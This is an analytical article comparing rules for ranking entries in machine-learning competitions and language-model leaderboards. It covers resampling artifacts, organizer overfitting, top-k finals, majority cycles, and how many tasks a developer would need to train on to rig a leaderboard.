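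Success Rate's bad result is at least partly an artifact of the resampling. The resampling function in Ranky, the package used for the experiments, draws with replacement by default, so the same candidate can appear several times, and Success Rate penalizes a candidate for each of its copies. With 13 candidates, as in AutoDL, only about one draw in 50,000 contains no copies.

Suppose a draw of 13 contains three copies of A, one of B, and nine weaker candidates that always lose to both. A beats B on 60% of the tasks. A's success rate is (9 + 0.6)/12 = 0.8, because ties with its other two copies don't count as wins, while B's is (9 + 3 × 0.4)/12 = 0.85. B ranks ahead only because A is in the draw three times. If ties counted as half a win, A's rate would be 0.883 and A would stay ahead.

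Ranky can also draw without replacement, which would test withdrawals without creating copies. Success Rate would then be exactly as stable as Average Rank on data without ties. Success Rate does handle copies badly, as Pavao and colleagues say, but an organizer who excludes duplicate entries has little reason to worry about its score here.

The AutoDL results for candidate stability are also noisy. The researchers could compare two rankings only on the candidates that appeared in both, and two draws from 13 candidates share about five on average.

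### Which rule the results favor

Pavao and colleagues write in the abstract that Average Rank "fares well" but that some pairwise methods can do better. But in the conclusion they recommend Relative Difference, mainly for its judge stability, and call Average Rank their favorite among the averaging methods. They fault Average Rank for ignoring the size of the differences between candidates and for producing ties. Copeland's method has both problems and usually produces more ties.

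The evidence for preferring one of the leading rules over another is weak. The tests used only five benchmarks, one of them artificial. The error bars are the standard deviation over resamplings divided by the square root of five, so they reflect the randomness of the resampling rather than how much the results differ between benchmarks. A rule with the best average might have come first on only one or two benchmarks. Brazdil and Soares had handled variation between datasets more carefully, using Friedman's test to check whether some methods do consistently better than others across datasets, and then Dunn's procedure to find which pairs differ.

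Pavao and colleagues averaged each measurement over the benchmarks, which means they also ranked the rules with the Mean, one of the worst performers in their own experiments. Pavao described the difficulty at a seminar in 2023: "We are trying to rank the ranking functions". He asked the audience how to solve this "meta-problem", and his slides contain no answer.

In his chapter from the same year, Pavão cites both this study and the one by Brazdil and Soares as evidence that Average Rank generalizes well and is stable. He suggests a weighted version when some tasks clearly matter more than others. He no longer mentions Relative Difference in his guidelines.

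## What the results mean for fair leaderboards

Pavão's 2023 chapter is part of a book on AI competitions that Guyon co-edited, but the advice is his own. He still defines Relative Difference there but leaves it out of his guidelines without saying why. He favors Average Rank partly because it is simple to compute and interpret.

His weighted version multiplies the places on each task by a weight before averaging. In the worked example, c2 is one place ahead of c3 on tasks 1 and 3 and one place behind on task 4, so c3 wins only if task 4 weighs more than tasks 1 and 3 together. Participants can read these weights in the rules and object to them, whereas nobody chose the unequal weights that the Mean gives to tasks.

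Pavão calls ranking on a single score a "random dictator". The score might come from a competition's only dataset or from the only run of each algorithm, and another dataset or run could have produced a different ranking. If the competition in the worked example had used only one of its four tasks, picked at random, c1 would have had a one in four chance of winning, although it comes last under all six rules.

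### Organizer overfitting

A lucky winner becomes less likely with more tasks but more likely with more participants. Pavão calls this a "sad paradox", because organizers count a competition as a success when many people enter. The result is organizer overfitting, where the winner suits the competition's tasks but does worse on new ones.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one algorithm's true score is 0.01 better than its rivals', the rivals are all equally good, and chance shifts each final score with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best algorithm then wins about 34% of the time against nine rivals, but only about 8% of the time against 99.

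In *Filtering participants improves generalization in competitions and benchmarks*, Pavao, Liu and Guyon (2022) studied a common remedy, admitting only the top k participants of a first phase to the final. If the first phase in the example is as noisy as the final and admits ten of the 100 algorithms, the best one wins about 13% of the time. It often fails to qualify, but a rival now has to be lucky in both phases to win.

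To find the best k, Guyon and colleagues simulated competitions. They started from a true ranking of n participants, swapped two neighbors chosen at random, and repeated this N times. They made the rankings for the first phase, the final and a later test in this way. The amount of noise is φ = N/n, the number of swaps per participant, and when φ is small the best k is approximately

k* ≈ round(1 − 1/ln φ).

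With 100 participants and 20 swaps, φ is 0.2 and ln φ is −1.61, so 1 − 1/ln φ is 1.62 and k* is 2, meaning only two participants should reach the final. Below a φ of about 0.14, k* is 1, so the leader of the first phase wins and the final doesn't affect the result. The number of participants affects k* only through φ. The formula breaks down as φ approaches 1, where k* grows without limit, and for a φ of 1.6 it gives −1.

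The evidence from real data is mixed. The 2022 paper's abstract reports that filtering reduced overfitting in several challenges and benchmarks. But Guyon's slides from a January 2022 talk show results for OpenML, AutoDL, Statlog and AutoML under the heading "Top-k does not always work".

The simulated noise may be part of the reason. When only neighbors swap, a weak algorithm has almost no chance of reaching the top, so a very small final does little harm. In the example with 99 equal rivals, any of them can get lucky, and a final of two gives the best algorithm only about a 10% chance, less than a final of ten does. An organizer would need to know what kind of noise the competition has before choosing k, and that is hard to learn from one competition.

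The slides give another reason to avoid a very small k. In the first phase, participants see their scores and can keep submitting. If only two will qualify, they have a strong incentive to tune their entries to the first phase's data or to cheat with extra accounts. Pavão cites a study of 120 Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting of this kind, but the incentive would be stronger if the first phase decided who could win.

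Guyon and colleagues therefore recommend letting everyone who beats the organizers' baseline into the final. Participants then have no reason to fight over the last spot, and Pavão expects them to accept this rule more readily than a fixed quota. The baseline can be a strong method from an earlier challenge. If it is weak, most participants will pass, and the rule will do little about organizer overfitting.

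### Cycles and reversals among language models

Other researchers have applied voting rules to language-model benchmarks. Vote'n'Rank, a framework by Rofin and colleagues, uses eight of them on benchmarks with many tasks. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues asked when Arrow's impossibility theorem doesn't apply, so that a single rule can give a consistent ranking and still satisfy IIA.

They found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, and in 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others under average rank. An organizer can't infer from either figure how often to expect the problem. Across all the combinations of models, metrics and subjects they tried, majority comparison gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings.

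They describe three conditions that rule out cycles, which are easiest to see with three models. A cycle such as ABC, BCA, CAB requires each model to come first once, second once and last once.

- Single-peakedness means, for three models, that at least one of them is never last.
- Group separability means that at least one of them is never in the middle. In general, every set of models must split into two groups that each metric ranks one entirely above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is better.
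- The third condition is near-consensus, where any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two guarantee a consistent majority ranking when the number of metrics is odd. On the subject of human aging, for example, a different model is best on each of accuracy, speed and brevity, but GPT-4-0613 is never last among the three models, so it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

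At least one condition held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the combinations of models and metrics. With accuracy metrics alone, single-peakedness held on every subject in 99% of combinations, but those four metrics differ only in how strictly they match the text of an answer, so their rankings could hardly differ. When the set included speed or length, the figure fell to 33%.

The conditions are stricter than they need to be. On OpenML, only four of 80 datasets met any of them, yet majority comparison gave a consistent ranking on 40. On another 21, the full ranking was inconsistent, but one model still beat every other. Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking first for a consistent ranking, then for an overall winner. If there is neither, the organizer can publish a shortlist and choose from it based on what matters most for the application. The shortlist is the smallest group of models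 that each beat every model outside it.

This is an argument for using majority comparison, and therefore Copeland's method, rather than Average Rank. But the voters in *Beyond Arrow* are metrics that trade off against each other. In its next study, the same group used tasks as voters and found a Condorcet winner on both benchmarks it examined.

### How many tasks it takes to rig a leaderboard

That second study, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, concerns a danger that the 2021 paper did not measure. Gordienko and colleagues took each model on a leaderboard in turn and calculated how many tasks its developer would have to train on to put it first. They assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score there and changes nothing elsewhere. The medians were:

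| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is Success Rate with ties counted as wins, so without ties it orders models exactly as Average Rank does.

A simplified case shows why win rate is so much harder to rig than the mean score. Suppose the leader of a 24-task benchmark scores 0.7 on every task and a typical model scores 0.4. If the typical model's developer trains it on a task, its score there rises to 1, which is 0.3 above the leader's, so training on 12 tasks is enough to match the leader's mean. Suppose also that the leader's win rate is 0.95 and the typical model's is 0.5. First place on a task brings a win rate of 1, which is only 0.05 above the leader's, so the developer has to train on 22 tasks to catch up.

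A model that comes first on half of the tasks cannot lose to any other model on more than half. A developer's model therefore never needs to come first on more than 12 of 24 tasks, or 29 of 57, to avoid losing a majority comparison. The medians in the table equal these limits.

These results favor Average Rank over majority rules, but they describe a typical model, and a developer who cheats to reach first place probably has a good model already. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on at most five tasks would have been enough for 0.33% of models to reach first place under majority comparison and 0.49% under mean win rate, or about 15 and 22 models. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two rules may be equally hard to rig among the strongest contenders. The mean was easier to rig, with 0.98% of models able to reach first place this way.

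Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate. That difficulty offers little protection, because standard solvers found the exact answer for both leaderboards.

Resistance to rigging is only one consideration in choosing how to rank models. HELM originally used mean win rate because its tasks have different metrics. In 2025 its new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, used the mean score instead, because a model's win rate depends on which other models are included and can change a lot when scores change slightly.

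### Choosing the rule from the data

Pavao had asked his seminar audience how to rank the ranking functions. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, offer a method called Aggregation by Consistency. It splits the judges at random into two groups, applies each candidate rule to each group, and measures how much the two rankings disagree. After many splits, it selects the rule with the lowest average disagreement. Disagreement is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, plus half a point for each pair tied in either ranking, so that a rule that ties everyone doesn't count as perfectly consistent.

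Formula One is the paper's most benchmark-like example, with races as judges and drivers as candidates. The sport changed its points system in 2003 and 2010, and each change made the season rankings more consistent. The recent systems were more consistent than Average Rank. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave the same ranking on both halves of every split, but it was not the same rule in every election.

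The 2021 paper's judge stability measures nearly the same thing. But Pavao and colleagues compared rankings from bootstrap samples, and two such samples share about 40% of the tasks on average, while the two halves of a split share none. They also averaged the results over five benchmarks to recommend one rule for general use. Berker and colleagues choose a rule for each dataset, which makes more sense if the best rule varies as much as it did in the city elections.

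A consistent ranking can be wrong, although in simulations with a known true ranking, Berker and colleagues found that the more consistent rules also came closer to the truth. They keep the method from choosing an alphabetical list by considering only rules that treat all candidates alike and all judges alike. Relative Difference meets that requirement, and its preference for steady candidates would probably help it get chosen, whether or not the organizer shares that preference. The 2021 generalization test is a useful safeguard because it compares a rule's ranking with the results on other tasks, instead of with another ranking from the same rule.

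The method can also lower a participant's rank when they improve on one task, because the improved result may lead the method to switch to a different rule. Berker and colleagues found such cases to be rare, but a participant could still lose a prize this way. An organizer can avoid the problem by choosing the rule from an earlier year's results and then keeping it fixed.

### What a leaderboard should publish

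Organizers should announce the ranking rule before they see any scores. In the worked example, an organizer who waits can make c2 win by choosing Average Rank or c3 win by choosing the Mean, and can defend either choice. Organizers should also announce the task weights, how ties are handled and how competitors qualify for the final. If they use Relative Difference, they must state whether the scores are accuracies or error rates.

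The full score matrix should be public too. Gordienko and colleagues could run both studies because HELM publishes its results by subject. With the matrix, a reader can remove a duplicate model or a doubtful task and see whether the winner changes.

Finally, each place needs a confidence interval. One way to get it is to rank the candidates on thousands of bootstrap samples of the tasks and take the range that contains the middle 95% of each candidate's places. In the worked example, four tasks are too few to separate c2 from c3 under Average Rank, since c2 stays ahead in 62.5% of all possible bootstrap samples, ties in 19% and falls behind in 18%.

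Resampling only the test examples within each task makes the intervals too narrow for a claim about new tasks. In the AutoML and AutoDL results, Pavão found that places varied more when he resampled the datasets than when he resampled the test examples. Changing the test examples can still alter a ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues resampled the MMLU questions and found that the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%. Most of those rankings had just three to five models.

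On the AutoDL tasks, rankings were unstable with fewer than 1,000 test examples and mostly settled by 10,000. Pavão also cites a rule of thumb from a 1998 paper by Guyon and others that the number of test examples needed is 100 divided by the best classifier's error rate. If that classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the test set needs 10,000 examples.

When the data can't separate two participants, the organizers can declare a tie. In the Global Wheat Detection challenge on Kaggle, the top three shared $15,000, and third place beat fourth by 0.0001. A feature selection challenge at the 2003 NIPS conference handled close results more carefully. For each pair of classifiers, the organizers gave a point only when a statistical test found a significant difference in error rates. Otherwise, they preferred the classifier that used fewer features.

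Users may want to know more than each algorithm's place. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) proposes estimating each algorithm's probability of winning a future dataset. In its example, three algorithms are compared on five datasets. One comes first once and second four times, while another comes first twice and third three times. If there are no ties, the third algorithm must also have won twice. The first algorithm has the best average place, 1.8, and beats each of the others on three of the five datasets, so Average Rank and Copeland's method both rank it first, even though it won only one dataset and the others won two each.
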